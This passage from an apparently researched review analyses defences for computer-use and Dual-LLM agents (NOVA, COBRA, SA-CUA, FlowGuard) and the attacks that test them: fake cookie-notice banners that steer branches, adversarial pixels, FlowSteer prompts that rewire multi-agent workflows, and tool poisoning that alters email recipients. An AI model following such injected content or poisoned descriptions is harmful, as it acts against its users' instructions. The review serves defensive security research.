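The researchers call this method NOVA and measured how it affects the size of the plans. In the table below, the "text tools" column covers 242 plans for AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents call functions such as send_email. The other two columns each cover 886 plans for OSWorld, the test environment with real desktop applications. For "screen, basic prompt", the planner had only general instructions and no verify_hypothesis function. For "screen, NOVA prompt", it had the function, the three-step cycle and advice on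 routine matters such as cookie notices.

| Average per plan | Text tools | Screen, basic prompt | Screen, NOVA prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches (if-statements) | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on the quarantined model | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

Foerster and colleagues' NOVA prompt accounts for a large part of the tenfold rise in branches, which they attribute to the unpredictability of a desktop. Moving from text tools to the screen triples the number of branches, and the NOVA prompt multiplies it by another 3.5. The extra branches are useful, since on the same 60 tasks the agent succeeded within three attempts on 11 with the basic prompt and on 35 with the NOVA prompt.

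A false answer at any of the 24 branches that depend on the quarantined model can change what the agent does. Plans for Chrome have the most of these branches, averaging 33.7, and a web browser is where strangers can most easily put something on the screen.

The researchers mention that a user could inspect the plan before it runs, which is an advantage over an agent that decides as it goes. But few users will read 213 lines of code for a task that takes several clicks, especially when about half of the steps are fallbacks that won't run.

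### An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice

In the attack experiments, the attacker knows the task and can roughly predict the plan, but has no access to the planner and controls only part of a web page, such as an advertising banner.

The attacker needs to predict only one routine in the plan. Nearly every plan that involves the web contains some version of "if a cookie notice is visible, find the accept button and click it", because the NOVA prompt recommends it. Predicting a whole plan would be hard, because when the planner wrote several plans for the same task, their paths had an average overlap of only 0.044, where 1 means identical.

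The attacker therefore makes his banner look like a cookie notice. If the page has no real notice, the quarantined model mistakes the banner for one, and the interpreter takes the cookie branch. The model then supplies the position of the fake button, and the click opens the attacker's website. The planner wrote all of these steps for a legitimate purpose, but the attack still worked when there were no further defences.

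Advertising networks usually check where a banner's link leads, so the researchers also tried an indirect route, in which the first fake notice leads to an ordinary website that doesn't check its banners, and a second fake notice there leads to the attacker's page. This works if the plan deals with cookies at least twice, because each search for a cookie button applies to whatever page is on the screen, and the plan doesn't record which page that should be. The attacker can also place the first notice on a page the agent is expected to visit later, which makes the redirection harder to spot.

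One possible safeguard is to compare the browser's address before and after the click, since accepting cookies shouldn't take anyone to another website. Ordinary code could do this without calling a model, but the attacker's page would already have loaded by then.

The second attack alters a banner's pixels so that it looks like random noise to a person but misleads the quarantined model. On drugs.com, the model was supposed to find the link to the natural products database. Instead, it gave the position of a link to a particular drug and explained that the drug counted as a natural product. The attack did not require the agent to click the banner. The researchers calculated the pixels using the internal workings of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, so the attack would be harder against a model the attacker could only query. They demonstrated it on one page and did not test versions that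 target several models at once, which they left to future work.

Foerster and colleagues call both attacks branch steering, but in the second the agent may take the same branch it would have taken without the attack. The condition "the link was found" evaluates to true either way, and only the coordinates are wrong. This resembles the Codex deletions, where the decision to delete a temporary folder was sound but the path was wrong.

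The harm such attacks can do depends on the user's plan. A single false answer can send the agent to another website or lead it into a dead end where the task fails. Diverting a bank transfer requires a plan that already includes a transfer, an agent that is logged in to the bank, and at least two consistent false answers, one for the recipient and one for the confirm button. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads something and sends something. The researchers conclude that the serious attacks are much harder, which seems right for a page where the attacker controls only a banner. After a successful redirect, however, the attacker writes the whole page and can coordinate any number of false answers.

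### What the checks caught and what they cost

The researchers tried two checks on the quarantined model's answers. In DOM Consistency, another model compares the proposed click with the DOM, the browser's structured description of the page. Multi-Modal Consensus adds a model from a different company that examines the screenshot.

The DOM check can recognise a simple image banner because the page labels it "Advertisement". It fails against banners that contain their own code, because the attacker's code replaces that label with one for a cookie notice. The screenshot check has to distinguish fake notices from real ones by appearance, which is difficult when the attacker can copy a real one.

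In ten runs each, DOM Consistency scored 60% against the image banners and Multi-Modal Consensus scored 50% against the banners with code. The paper presents these figures as detection rates, but its explanation of them includes runs in which the attack failed because the plan handled cookies differently, so it is unclear how much the checks contributed. In some of those runs, the plan had searched specifically for a button, which an image banner can't contain. Restricting searches to the expected type of element may be an easy improvement, at least against simple banners.

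The checks also stopped legitimate work. Over five attempts at each of 17 harmless tasks, DOM Consistency raised false alarms on four tasks and Multi-Modal Consensus on three. Both raised false alarms on three of the eight Chrome tasks, nearly always because they mistook a genuine cookie notice for a fake. Tuning them to catch more attacks would presumably cause more false alarms. The pixel attack got past even the strictest version because the agent clicked a real link and the quarantined model generated a plausible reason for the click.

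Single-shot planning alone used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, and adding Multi-Modal Consensus raised this to about 6.6 times. The cost of the 17 tasks rose from $5.40 to $18.37.

The researchers also tested Fides, a variant of the Dual-LLM design that asks the planner for one step at a time and hides the results of earlier steps. To let Fides branch based on what was on the screen, they had to show the planner some yes-or-no answers. Enough of these answers could reveal the screen's contents, so the researchers limited how many times the planner could use each one. Fides solved about as many tasks as single-shot planning but used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

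### What the OSWorld percentages measure

The paper reports that the protected agent retains up to 57% of frontier models' performance and improves small models' performance by up to 19%. Neither figure is a success rate on OSWorld.

The 57% is 62 of 109 tasks, all of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection in one attempt of at most 15 steps. When a separate planner wrote the program and Claude only read the screen, the agent solved those 62 within five attempts, and 31 (28%) on the first. The 15-step limit also lowered the unprotected model's score on the whole benchmark, which was 37.7%, compared with a published 58.1% with 50 steps.

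The 19% is a relative gain across all 369 benchmark tasks. UI-TARS scored 24.4% unprotected and 29.0% inside the protected agent, a difference of 4.6 percentage points. But the protected agent had three attempts at each task, while the unprotected model had one. Both scores also include 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as solved by default because it can't check them automatically. On the other 339 tasks, the unprotected model solved 60 in its single attempt and the protected agent solved 51 in its first, so with equal attempts the small model did slightly worse with protection.

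Counting the best of several attempts makes sense in a benchmark that resets the desktop each time, but a user who wants to send one email can't let the agent try five times and keep the best result. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that their figures depend on someone being able to pick out the successful attempt. They say the planner could write several plans in parallel for a selector to choose between, but they did not build a selector.

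Planner quality mattered much more than the choice of quarantined model. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved unprotected, three quarantined models succeeded on 39, 40 and 41 within five attempts. In a comparison of nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded on 12 and the two weakest on four each. A better planner can make the agent more useful without weakening control-flow integrity.

### FlowSteer and the trusted prompt

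The Dual-LLM design assumes that the planner's input is safe, as Willison stated in his original proposal. It fully trusts everything the user types, so it fails if someone tricks the user into pasting untrusted text. *FLOWSTEER* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an attacker can write part of the prompt.

FlowSteer targets multi-agent systems in which a planner divides a task into subtasks, assigns each to an agent, and decides which agents pass their results to which others. In one example, a panel of agents assesses a proposal to restrict the programming languages allowed in safety-critical software. One agent examines the theory, another the engineering, and a third the existing standards, before the panel makes a recommendation. The FlowSteer prompt adds a misleading but authoritative-sounding argument about the theory, along with an instruction to the planner not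 to send the theoretical assessment to the standards reviewer for checking.

To construct such prompts, the researchers first studied how the system handled the clean task. They tampered with one subtask at a time to find which most influenced the final answer, and wrote the misleading argument to suit that subtask. They also scored each link between agents by how far the receiving agent's output moved towards the attacker's conclusion. The attacker wants to keep the highest-scoring link, e⁺, and remove the lowest-scoring link, e⁻.

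The planner writes a new workflow when it receives the altered prompt. The new subtasks may have different names, so a model matches each one to its closest original. Ê is the set of links in the new workflow after this matching. The "preserve" measure is the share of cases where e⁺ ∈ Ê, "suppress" is the share where e⁻ ∉ Ê, and "joint" is the share where both are true.

The next table compares FlowSteer with a naive attack that only appends a misleading argument to the prompt. Each cell gives the naive attack's result first. The tasks are 108 analytical problems from the MisinfoTask benchmark, and an attack succeeds if a judge model classifies the final answer as supporting the attacker's conclusion.

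| Model | Preserve | Suppress | Joint | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% → 72% | 25% → 44% | 15% → 30% | 30% → 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% → 79% | 49% → 48% | 26% → 35% | 15% → 64% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 67% → 97% | 29% → 90% | 12% → 87% | 12% → 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% → 91% | 37% → 74% | 18% → 67% | 13% → 56% |

On a second benchmark of more open-ended tasks, FlowSteer raised Gemini's rate from 8% to 63%. The paper's claim of an increase of "up to 55%" refers to this 55-point rise, and applies when the planner and the other agents use the same model. With a stronger Gemini planner, the increase was 63 points.

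The prompts clearly changed the workflows, but most of the attack's success seems to come from a persuasive argument that fits one of the subtasks. Of the four models, Qwen followed the instructions about links most closely, yet the attack succeeded least often on it. When Li and colleagues kept the misleading argument but left out the instructions about links, the attack still succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 66% for the full version. On Gemini, leaving them out slightly raised the success rate. On Qwen, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with instructions about randomly chosen links and 52% with instructions about carefully chosen ones.

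Asking outright for the attacker's conclusion sometimes worked as well as FlowSteer, particularly on the open-ended tasks, but people could see what such a prompt was trying to do. Human reviewers judged 94.67% of the direct requests malicious, but only 0.33% of the FlowSteer prompts, the same rate as for harmless prompts with extra guidance. A user might therefore paste in a FlowSteer prompt, mistaking it for a helpful template. An attacker also doesn't need inside access to the system, since the attack on GPT-4o-mini still succeeded 45% of the time when the researchers inferred the workflow from the system's answers alone.

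The experiments did not include CaMeL or any other Dual-LLM system, and they measured wrong answers rather than harmful tool calls, so they don't show how easily an attacker could get CaMeL's planner to write a harmful program. But isolating the planner from web pages and emails offers no protection against text that is already in the prompt. If an attacker's text influenced the planner this way, control-flow integrity would still hold, because the agent would carry out the plan P as written, even though the attacker had helped to write it.

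Two defences that inspect the workflow after planning gave inconsistent results. On MisinfoTask, both raised the attack success rate against Gemini from 64% to 73%, although one cut it from 63% to 22% on the open-ended tasks. Li and colleagues propose FlowGuard, which rewrites the prompt before the planner sees it. FlowGuard keeps the user's objective, turns strict orders about the workflow into suggestions, and presents outside claims as evidence for the agents to assess. It reduced the attack success rate by up to 34 percentage points and had little effect on harmless prompts, but 22% to 46% of the attacks still succeeded, depending on the model and benchmark.

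## Limiting what each branch may do with COBRA

A Dual-LLM agent can't leave its plan, but false data can still make it take the wrong branch within the plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a failure of data-flow integrity. Data-flow integrity means that untrusted data can't influence the choice of branch or set an action's critical values. The paper's system, COBRA, fixes in advance which websites, operations and values each branch may use. Four of the five researchers also worked on the first branch-steering experiments.

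To write the definition in the earlier notation, split the agent's observations into a trusted part t and an untrusted part u, so that the path it follows is π(t, u). Data-flow integrity then requires

π(t, u) = π(t, u′) for all u and u′,

and the critical values in each action must also stay the same. Taken literally, this rules out many ordinary requests. If a user wants a lamp only if it costs $50 or less, and the shop's page is untrusted, the agent can't do the job unless the page influences its choice. COBRA therefore enforces a weaker rule, under which an untrusted value may select a branch or fill in a parameter if it satisfies the constraints in the plan.

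### One purchase, step by step

Zingrillo and colleagues use the example of a branch that depends on whether a displayed price is at most $50. A user might ask the agent to buy a particular lamp if the price meets that condition, and otherwise add it to a wish list.

COBRA first looks for an agent sitemap, a list of the operations a website offers and the named fields in each request. The idea comes from *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which restricts browser agents at the level of HTTP, the protocol browsers use to send requests to websites. It works at this level because an HTTP request identifies the operation, such as placing an order, which the click that produced it doesn't. The user has to approve the sitemap, and COBRA stores a digital fingerprint of it so that any later edit requires fresh approval.

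The planner then writes a program from the user's request and the approved sitemap. If the request omits a critical value that no authorised source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it at this stage. Web page content cannot trigger such a question later.

Ordinary code parses the program and records its branches and the variable each condition depends on. Here it finds two branches and one condition, which depends on the price. The planner model then attaches constraints to each branch, still without having seen any page from the current run. For the lamp, the constraints might look like this.

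| Branch | Operation allowed | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Price at most $50 | Place an order at this shop | The item is the lamp, and the price field matches the price the agent read |
| Price above $50 | Add to the wish list at this shop | The item is the lamp |

The agent opens the shop's page only at this point. The quarantined model reads the screen and must return a number or report that it can't see a price. If it keeps returning something else, COBRA stops with an error. Suppose the model returns 40. Ordinary code compares 40 with 50 and selects the purchase branch. A component called the Branch Resolution Hub then activates that branch's constraints, so the order's price must be $40.

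When the agent clicks through the checkout, a proxy, a program between the browser and the internet, intercepts the resulting request. The proxy lets the order through if the price field contains $40 but blocks it if the field contains $80, even though the page displayed $40.

COBRA withdraws a branch's permissions when the branch ends. A nested branch inherits the constraints of the branches around it. A second proxy applies the same constraints to tools that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services.

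Foerster and colleagues had predicted in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that any data-flow defence for computer-use agents would be probabilistic, because rules written for tools with specific meanings don't carry over to clicks. COBRA avoids part of this problem by checking requests, which ordinary code can do exactly, but a language model still reads the screen and writes the constraints.

### How STEER-Bench tests each component

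To test COBRA, the team built STEER-Bench, which has 101 tasks in nine domains, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to a patient's medication dose. The benchmark has 199 attack cells and 138 benign cells, where a cell is one task under one configuration. There are fewer benign cells because several attacks on the same task can share one benign run.

The attacks fall into nine groups, each aimed at one component of COBRA. The researchers ran every attack against the complete system and again with the targeted component switched off. If an attack succeeds only in the second run, that component stopped it in the first. Complete COBRA blocked every attack, so the table shows the success rates without the component and against two other agents. A dash means those agents lack the feature under attack.

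| What the attacker tries to do | Attack cells | Component off | Dual-LLM agent | Standard agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a value in a permitted request | 26 | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Redirect a request to another site or operation | 24 | 100% | 88% | 92% |
| Misuse an MCP tool | 15 | 67% | – | – |
| Switch an operation between website and MCP tool | 72 | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Supply a critical value from an untrusted source | 33 | 55% | 100% | 100% |
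| Alter an approved site or tool description | 5 | 80% | – | – |
| Add an action outside the plan | 9 | 67% | 89% | 89% |
| Use a permission left over from an earlier branch | 10 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Get past constraints in four nested branches | 5 | 80% | 100% | 100% |

On average, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against the standard agent and 89.5% against the Dual-LLM agent. The standard agent was a single model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which looked at the screen before each step. The Dual-LLM agent used GPT-5 as its planner and UI-TARS to read the screen, as COBRA did.

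The averages of 94.4% and 89.5% are less exact than they look. According to the text, only 74 attack cells suit agents without COBRA's extra features, but no whole number of successes out of 74 gives either figure. Both figures match the table's percentages when weighted by the full size of each group, 179 cells in all. With that weighting, the 72 attacks that switch between website and tool make up 40% of each average.

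UI-TARS is also a small model. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) used Claude's computer-use service to test two larger models on ten prompt injection attacks they considered hard. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten. Two succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, both phishing emails from a lookalike sender. The attacks were different, but the results suggest that 94.4% is too high an estimate for agents built on the strongest current models.

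On benign tasks, COBRA kept 97% of the Dual-LLM agent's utility. It wrongly blocked legitimate actions in four of the 138 cells, or 2.9%. All four false positives came from two groups of tasks, three from those on expiring permissions and one from those with nested branches, although these groups contain only 15 of the 199 attack cells. Plans with many branches may cause false alarms more often than this average, and the desktop plans that Foerster and colleagues studied had almost 40 if-statements on average.

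### What the 0% measures

In STEER-Bench, an attack counts as successful if the harmful action it targets violates the constraints in force at that moment. COBRA's proxies are designed to block those actions. The 0% success rate is therefore good evidence that the proxies work and that the planner's constraints covered the violations the researchers anticipated. It is weak evidence about false data that satisfies the constraints, because such an attack doesn't count as a success.

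Suppose the refund agent ran under COBRA, with a payment branch that allows one refund of up to $100 to the card used for the order. A customer sends a photograph of someone else's broken lamp. The quarantined model reports damage, ordinary code evaluates the condition as true, and the agent requests a $90 refund. The request satisfies every constraint, so COBRA's proxy lets it through as designed, even though the agent has taken the wrong branch.

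A stricter plan could require the verdict on damage to come from an authorised source, such as the courier's inspection records. COBRA would then reject the same verdict if it came only from the customer. The 33 STEER-Bench attacks on critical values test this kind of rule, and COBRA blocked all of them. However, many couriers don't inspect lamps, and the rule only helps when an authorised source exists.

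Let K_b be the set of requests that the plan allows in branch b. COBRA guarantees that every request it checks in branch b belongs to K_b, but not that b is the right branch. If L(r) is the loss when the agent sends request r without good reason, then the most that one request can cost is

max L(r), taken over every r in any K_b that false data can select.

For the refund agent, this limit is $100. Such a limit is useful for a shop but much less useful for an agent that approves or rejects loans, since even an approval that goes to the right applicant for the right amount can be a serious mistake.

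COBRA therefore limits the harm from a wrong decision, but it secures the decision itself only when the plan can tie the condition to a source that the attacker doesn't control. This is weaker than data-flow integrity, which doesn't allow untrusted data to influence the branch at all. Meng and colleagues state the same limit more explicitly for ceLLMate, which checks whether a policy permits a request but not whether untrusted data caused it.

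The threat model also favours the defender by assuming that the attacker knows how COBRA works but can't see the plan or adapt to it. In practice, an attacker could guess much of the plan. The fake cookie notices in the earlier experiments relied on a routine that nearly every web plan contains, and a shop may publish its refund limit.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites a study in which adaptive attacks bypassed twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. COBRA's checks should be harder to bypass than a classifier, because knowing an exact rule doesn't help an attacker send a request that breaks it, though it does help him choose data that satisfies it. For example, if he knows that the user will pay up to $50, he can display a price of $49.

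An adaptive attacker might also find a constraint that the planner omitted. If the 199 attack cells were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%. But many cells share a task, so they aren't fully independent, and the figure applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark.

Dongol's work suggests another gap. He used a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs, to analyse simplified agents, including Dual-LLM agents that label each value as private or public. In one example, the plan branches on the quarantined model's answer and sends the attacker a constant. The message contains nothing private, so it passes the label check, but the attacker learns something from the branch the agent took. Dongol didn't analyse COBRA, but its constraints could presumably allow the same leak, because the plan would permit each message.

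### The attacks that count as in scope

Zingrillo and colleagues also tested COBRA on 1,312 attacks from four existing benchmarks. They report that it blocked all 1,259 attacks they count as within its threat model.

| Benchmark | Attacks | In scope | Why the rest are out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | 51 | 21 | 30 use channels that the HTTP proxy can't inspect, such as email protocols |
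| WASP | 21 | 19 | 2 depend on the meaning of text in a permitted request |
| MCPTox | 1,223 | 1,210 | 13 use the same tool calls as legitimate requests |
| MCPSecBench | 17 | 9 | 8 mostly target other parts of the system, such as software bugs |

These exclusions don't change the overall result much. The 30 OS-Harm attacks failed anyway, because separating the planner from the screen was enough to stop them, as it was in the ordinary Dual-LLM agent. If the other 23 had all succeeded, the attack success rate would still have been only 1.8%. No check on requests could be expected to stop some of the eight MCPSecBench attacks. For example, *MCPSecBench* (2025) includes a faulty client program that lets a malicious server run commands on the user's computer.

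*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) accounts for 96% of the attacks in scope, so the combined figure mostly reflects one kind of attack, tool poisoning. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides an instruction in a tool's description. The agent reads the description when it connects to the server and then misuses a different, legitimate tool, for example by changing the recipient of an email. COBRA compares the call with the active branch's constraints and blocks the wrong recipient.

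In the original MCPTox study, the attacks had an average success rate of 36.5% across 20 model settings, with a maximum of 72.8%. Zingrillo and colleagues report a 100% success rate without enforcement. The difference suggests that their test began with a malicious call already made, so it measures how well the proxy works rather than how often the poisoned description would mislead an agent. Similarly, in the 21 OS-Harm cases, they told the agent to follow any instructions it found on the screen. All 21 unauthorised requests succeeded without the proxy, and none succeeded with it.

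In the 13 MCPTox cases, the agent makes exactly the call the user wanted, but the server does something harmful with it. For example, a compromised notes service might save the user's note and also send a copy to someone else. The proxy receives the same tool name and arguments whether or not the server is compromised, so no constraint on the call can separate the two situations.

### Why COBRA needs site descriptions

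The WASP results show how much COBRA depends on sitemaps. WASP plants prompt injections in copies of the code-hosting site GitLab and the forum Reddit. Without a sitemap, COBRA can only restrict which sites the agent contacts, so it blocked the five attacks that tried to reach another site, but the 14 that misused the site the agent was already on all succeeded. With sitemaps, none of the 19 attacks succeeded, and the agent still completed all the benign tasks.

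In one of these attacks, the user asks the agent to comment on a GitLab issue, but the injected text gets the agent to add a deploy key, which gives its holder access to a code repository. Both requests go to GitLab, so a list of permitted sites allows both. A sitemap distinguishes posting a comment from adding a key.

These tests mainly cover actions outside the plan rather than branch steering. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes WASP as pairing 21 attacker goals with only two benign tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that the agent can post the comment without reading the issue. In its version of the task, if the issue mentions critical data loss, the agent promises to deal with it now, and otherwise it promises a reply on Monday. An attacker who writes the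 issue could invent the data loss, and COBRA's constraints would permit the urgent reply because the user had authorised it.

Websites rarely publish agent sitemaps, so the team built MESA, a tool that explores a site and drafts one for people to review. Without human corrections, its drafts covered every operation needed for 18 of 26 Reddit tasks and 18 of 25 tasks on other websites. An omission can weaken security as well as utility, because COBRA can't constrain a field that the sitemap doesn't list.

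### The cost in completed tasks

Zingrillo and colleagues measured how much work COBRA still completes on OSWorld-MCP, a version of the OSWorld desktop tests that adds MCP tools. Each agent had up to five attempts at each of 361 tasks. The table compares the same models with and without COBRA.

| Model | Standard agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 184 (51.0%) | 140 (38.8%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 152 (42.1%) | 92 (25.5%) |

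With Sonnet 5, COBRA completed 44 fewer tasks than the standard agent, a drop of nearly a quarter. The paper also reports an improvement from 23.5% for UI-TARS alone to 36.8% for COBRA with UI-TARS and a GPT-5 planner. The second setup adds a much stronger model as well as the protection, so the comparison doesn't show how much the protection itself reduces task completion.

The effect varied by application. Sonnet 5 completed 14 of 47 spreadsheet tasks, down from 35, and 16 of 93 tasks that involve several applications, down from 34. But it improved from 9 to 16 of 26 tasks in the image editor GIMP, and from 14 to 18 of 23 in the code editor VS Code. The researchers attribute the overall loss to the difficulty of planning for screens that the planner can't see.

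The sites in these tests had no approved sitemaps, so COBRA only restricted which sites the agent could contact. Its limits on individual operations, which stopped the 14 same-site attacks in WASP, might block more legitimate work. On the MCPTox tasks, where COBRA did constrain individual calls, the agent completed 79% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 100% without enforcement. The researchers attribute most of that loss to poor plans rather than the proxy.

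As in the earlier Dual-LLM tests, allowing five attempts makes the agent look better. With GPT-5 and UI-TARS, COBRA completed 133 tasks within five attempts but only 78, or 21.6%, on the first. To improve first-attempt results, the team writes five plans and merges them into one program with more alternatives. This raised first-attempt completions to 105, or 29.1%, and the average cost from $0.33 to $0.59 per task. Merging also puts more branches into each plan.

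### A price that appears only on the screen

In the lamp example, the proxy could check the price because the order request had a price field. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that a checkout request may contain only item numbers, leaving the shop to calculate the total. COBRA then has to rely on the price the quarantined model reads, and an advertisement or customer review could display a convincing fake price. If the true price is $80 and the model reads $40, the agent places an order that passes every check. Meng and colleagues use a $50 limit on Amazon purchases as their main example in ceLLMate, and a request without the total would cause the same problem there.

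The shop could solve this by including the total in the request, or by offering an MCP tool that takes a maximum price. The user could also pay with a card that has a $50 limit, so that the bank checks the real amount. In all three cases, ordinary code can compare the true price with the limit.

Seip and colleagues try to verify the value itself. Their system, SA-CUA, keeps the planner from seeing the parts of the screen that outsiders can influence. When the quarantined model extracts a value from a hidden part, the planner can't read the value or use it in an important action until SA-CUA has endorsed it. A component that hasn't seen the value uses trusted sources, such as the user's contact book, to work out what to expect, and code checks whether the value matches. An attacker can make this check fail but can't get a value of his choosing accepted.

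The team tested SA-CUA on 78 tasks in which an attacker had replaced a correct value with a false one of the same type, such as a lookalike email address. No attack succeeded against SA-CUA. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the planner, SA-CUA completed 69.2% of these tasks, compared with 60.3% for the unprotected agent, which sometimes used the false value. But on 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks, SA-CUA completed 38.9%, compared with 58.3% for the unprotected agent. The researchers did not test COBRA, so there is no direct comparison of the two systems.

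SA-CUA may not solve the price problem either. Seip and colleagues argue that a single bit of false data can steer an agent into the wrong branch. But their system usually shows the planner any item that is only a price, a date or a similar short value, because it is too short to contain an instruction. A fake price could get through this exception and mislead the agent without containing an instruction.

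They also acknowledge that some conditions have no independent source to check. For example, a user might ask the agent to buy a laptop that meets a certain condition, when the only evidence is the seller's description. SA-CUA can't endorse the seller's claim, so it can't complete the purchase safely without asking the user. COBRA could complete it if the plan accepts the seller's page as a source. Its constraints might keep the price within the user's budget, but the laptop could still be the wrong one.

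## How much of the branching code in real agents is tested

COBRA's proxies and the payment lookup that Amit recommends for Varda move part of a decision from the model to ordinary code. This helps only if the code takes the right branch. Developers write automated tests to find mistakes in code, and they can measure how much of the code those tests check.

### Three measures on a five-line function

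Suppose a programmer writes this function for the refund agent. The harness runs it whenever the model calls the refund tool, and returns the result to the model as an observation.

```python
def refund(call, bank):
    status = "paid"
    if call["amount"] < 100:
        bank.pay(call["amount"])
    return status
```

The programmer writes one test, which uses an amount of $38 and a stand-in for the bank. It checks that the stand-in received a payment and that the result was "paid". The test passes and runs all five lines, so the line coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, is 100%.

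But the condition on line 3 was true in that test. If the amount is $240, the function skips the payment but still returns "paid". The agent then tells the customer that the refund has gone through and never passes the case to staff.

Branch coverage is the share of branches that the tests run at least once. If a program has a single condition with two outcomes and the tests produce only one of them, branch coverage is 50%. *Branch coverage measurement*, a manual page for the widely used Python tool coverage.py, has a similar example. The tool flags any line that could lead to two places but only led to one during the tests.

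The programmer corrects the function so that it returns "paid" only after a payment, and adds a test with $240. Branch coverage rises to 100%, but it would also be 100% if the two tests ran the function without checking anything.

Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults. A tool makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program but fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. Changing "<" to ">" in the refund function creates a mutant that the $38 test kills. Changing "<" to "<=" creates one that survives, because it gives the same results as the original for $38 and $240. With these two mutants, the score is 50%. A third test at exactly $100 would kill the survivor and check whether the shop's limit includes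 $100.

### Ten agents and their tests

Xiong and colleagues applied these measures to ten open-source agents. Each had at least 10,000 GitHub stars, a release within the previous 18 months and a test suite that the researchers could run. The last requirement excludes agents without working tests, so the average open-source agent may be less thoroughly tested than these ten.

The researchers separately measured the code that depends on model output. An analysis tool finds this code by marking every place where the agent calls a model, then following the reply as the program stores it in variables, passes it to functions and returns it. It also marks any code that uses a marked value or runs only when a condition on a marked value holds. The tool repeats this until it finds nothing new to mark.

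The tool would mark the condition on line 3 of the refund function because the amount comes from the model. It would also mark the payment on line 4, even if the shop always paid a fixed sum, because line 4 runs only when the condition is true. The tool usually doesn't mark code that sets up the connection to a model.

On average, this model-dependent code contains 22.35% of an agent's lines but 31.71% of its branches. It probably branches more because the harness has to parse each reply, find the right tool and handle malformed answers. The next table shows how much of this code each agent's own tests check.

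| Agent | Lines covered | Branches covered | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.83% | 83.09% | 70.94% |
| Roo Code | 68.14% | 62.18% | 60.86% |
| OpenHands | 54.91% | 53.42% | 41.66% |
| OpenClaw | 56.73% | 50.55% | 53.18% |
| Aider | 53.87% | 48.93% | 35.10% |
| SWE-agent | 44.81% | 44.15% | 24.11% |
| PR-Agent | 27.09% | 25.76% | 16.91% |
| Browser Use | 28.30% | 25.48% | 25.23% |
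| GPT Researcher | 10.67% | 11.49% | 4.47% |
| RD-Agent | 5.39% | 6.73% | 3.58% |
| Average | 44.27% | 41.18% | 33.60% |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that developers give this critical code too little attention. Much of it is untested, but developers don't seem to neglect the model-dependent branches in particular. Average branch coverage was even lower across the agents' entire codebases, at 36.84%, and six of the ten agents had better branch coverage in their model-dependent code than overall. However, eight of the ten had lower line coverage in their model-dependent code than overall.

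The mutation scores suggest that more coverage alone would not be enough. About 38% of the artificial faults were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that was run by tests that all still passed. On these averages, tests detected only a little more than half of the faults they reached.

### Which conditions go untested

The researchers also looked at the tests for the 700 model-dependent conditions they had sampled. The tests produced every outcome of 25.57% of these conditions and only some outcomes of another 24.57%. The tests never reached the remaining 49.86%.

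Coverage depended on what the condition was for. Tests fully covered 63 of the 165 conditions that handle tool calls (38%), but only 14 of the 98 that control orchestration (14%), which coordinates the agent's steps and components. Tests never reached 62 of those 98 conditions. For error recovery, they fully covered 9 of 51 conditions (18%).

Coverage was also low for conditions that check a size or threshold, such as the $100 limit in the refund function. Tests fully covered only 18.69% of them, compared with half of the conditions that apply a policy. More than 55% of the conditions that read observations never ran in any test. These deserve more attention because the false balances and fake buttons described earlier also reach the agent through observations.

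Xiong and colleagues think the difference comes from how easily a tester can set up each case. A tool usually has a schema, a list of its arguments and their types, so a tester can see which values to try. A policy check is often a separate function, which the tester can replace with one that always allows or always refuses. An orchestration condition may depend on several earlier tool calls, their results and the state they left behind, all of which the tester has to recreate.

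They offer this as a possible explanation and did not test it directly, but it fits the results of a larger survey. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) covered 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications. Tools and workflow code together received more than 70% of the testing effort, and tools alone accounted for 29.7% of the tests in frameworks and 40.1% in applications. If developers write that many tests for workflows, difficulty explains the poor coverage of orchestration better than neglect does, although the two studies classify code differently.

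A comparison between Kimi Code and OpenClaw also supports the explanation. Both use mocks, which return scripted replies in place of a real model or service. Kimi Code's developers built reusable tools for making them. Some produce model replies with all the required fields, while others play back sequences of replies or imitate the servers the agent contacts. OpenClaw's tests also contain many mocks, but its developers assembled them case by case, which makes it harder to vary a situation. Still, OpenClaw has about five times as much code as Kimi Code and only four times as many tests, so its size may explain some of the gap.

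### HarnessTester and contracts between components

To fill these gaps, Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester. It finds model-dependent code that the existing tests don't reach, prompts a language model to write a test that would reach it, then runs and refines that test.

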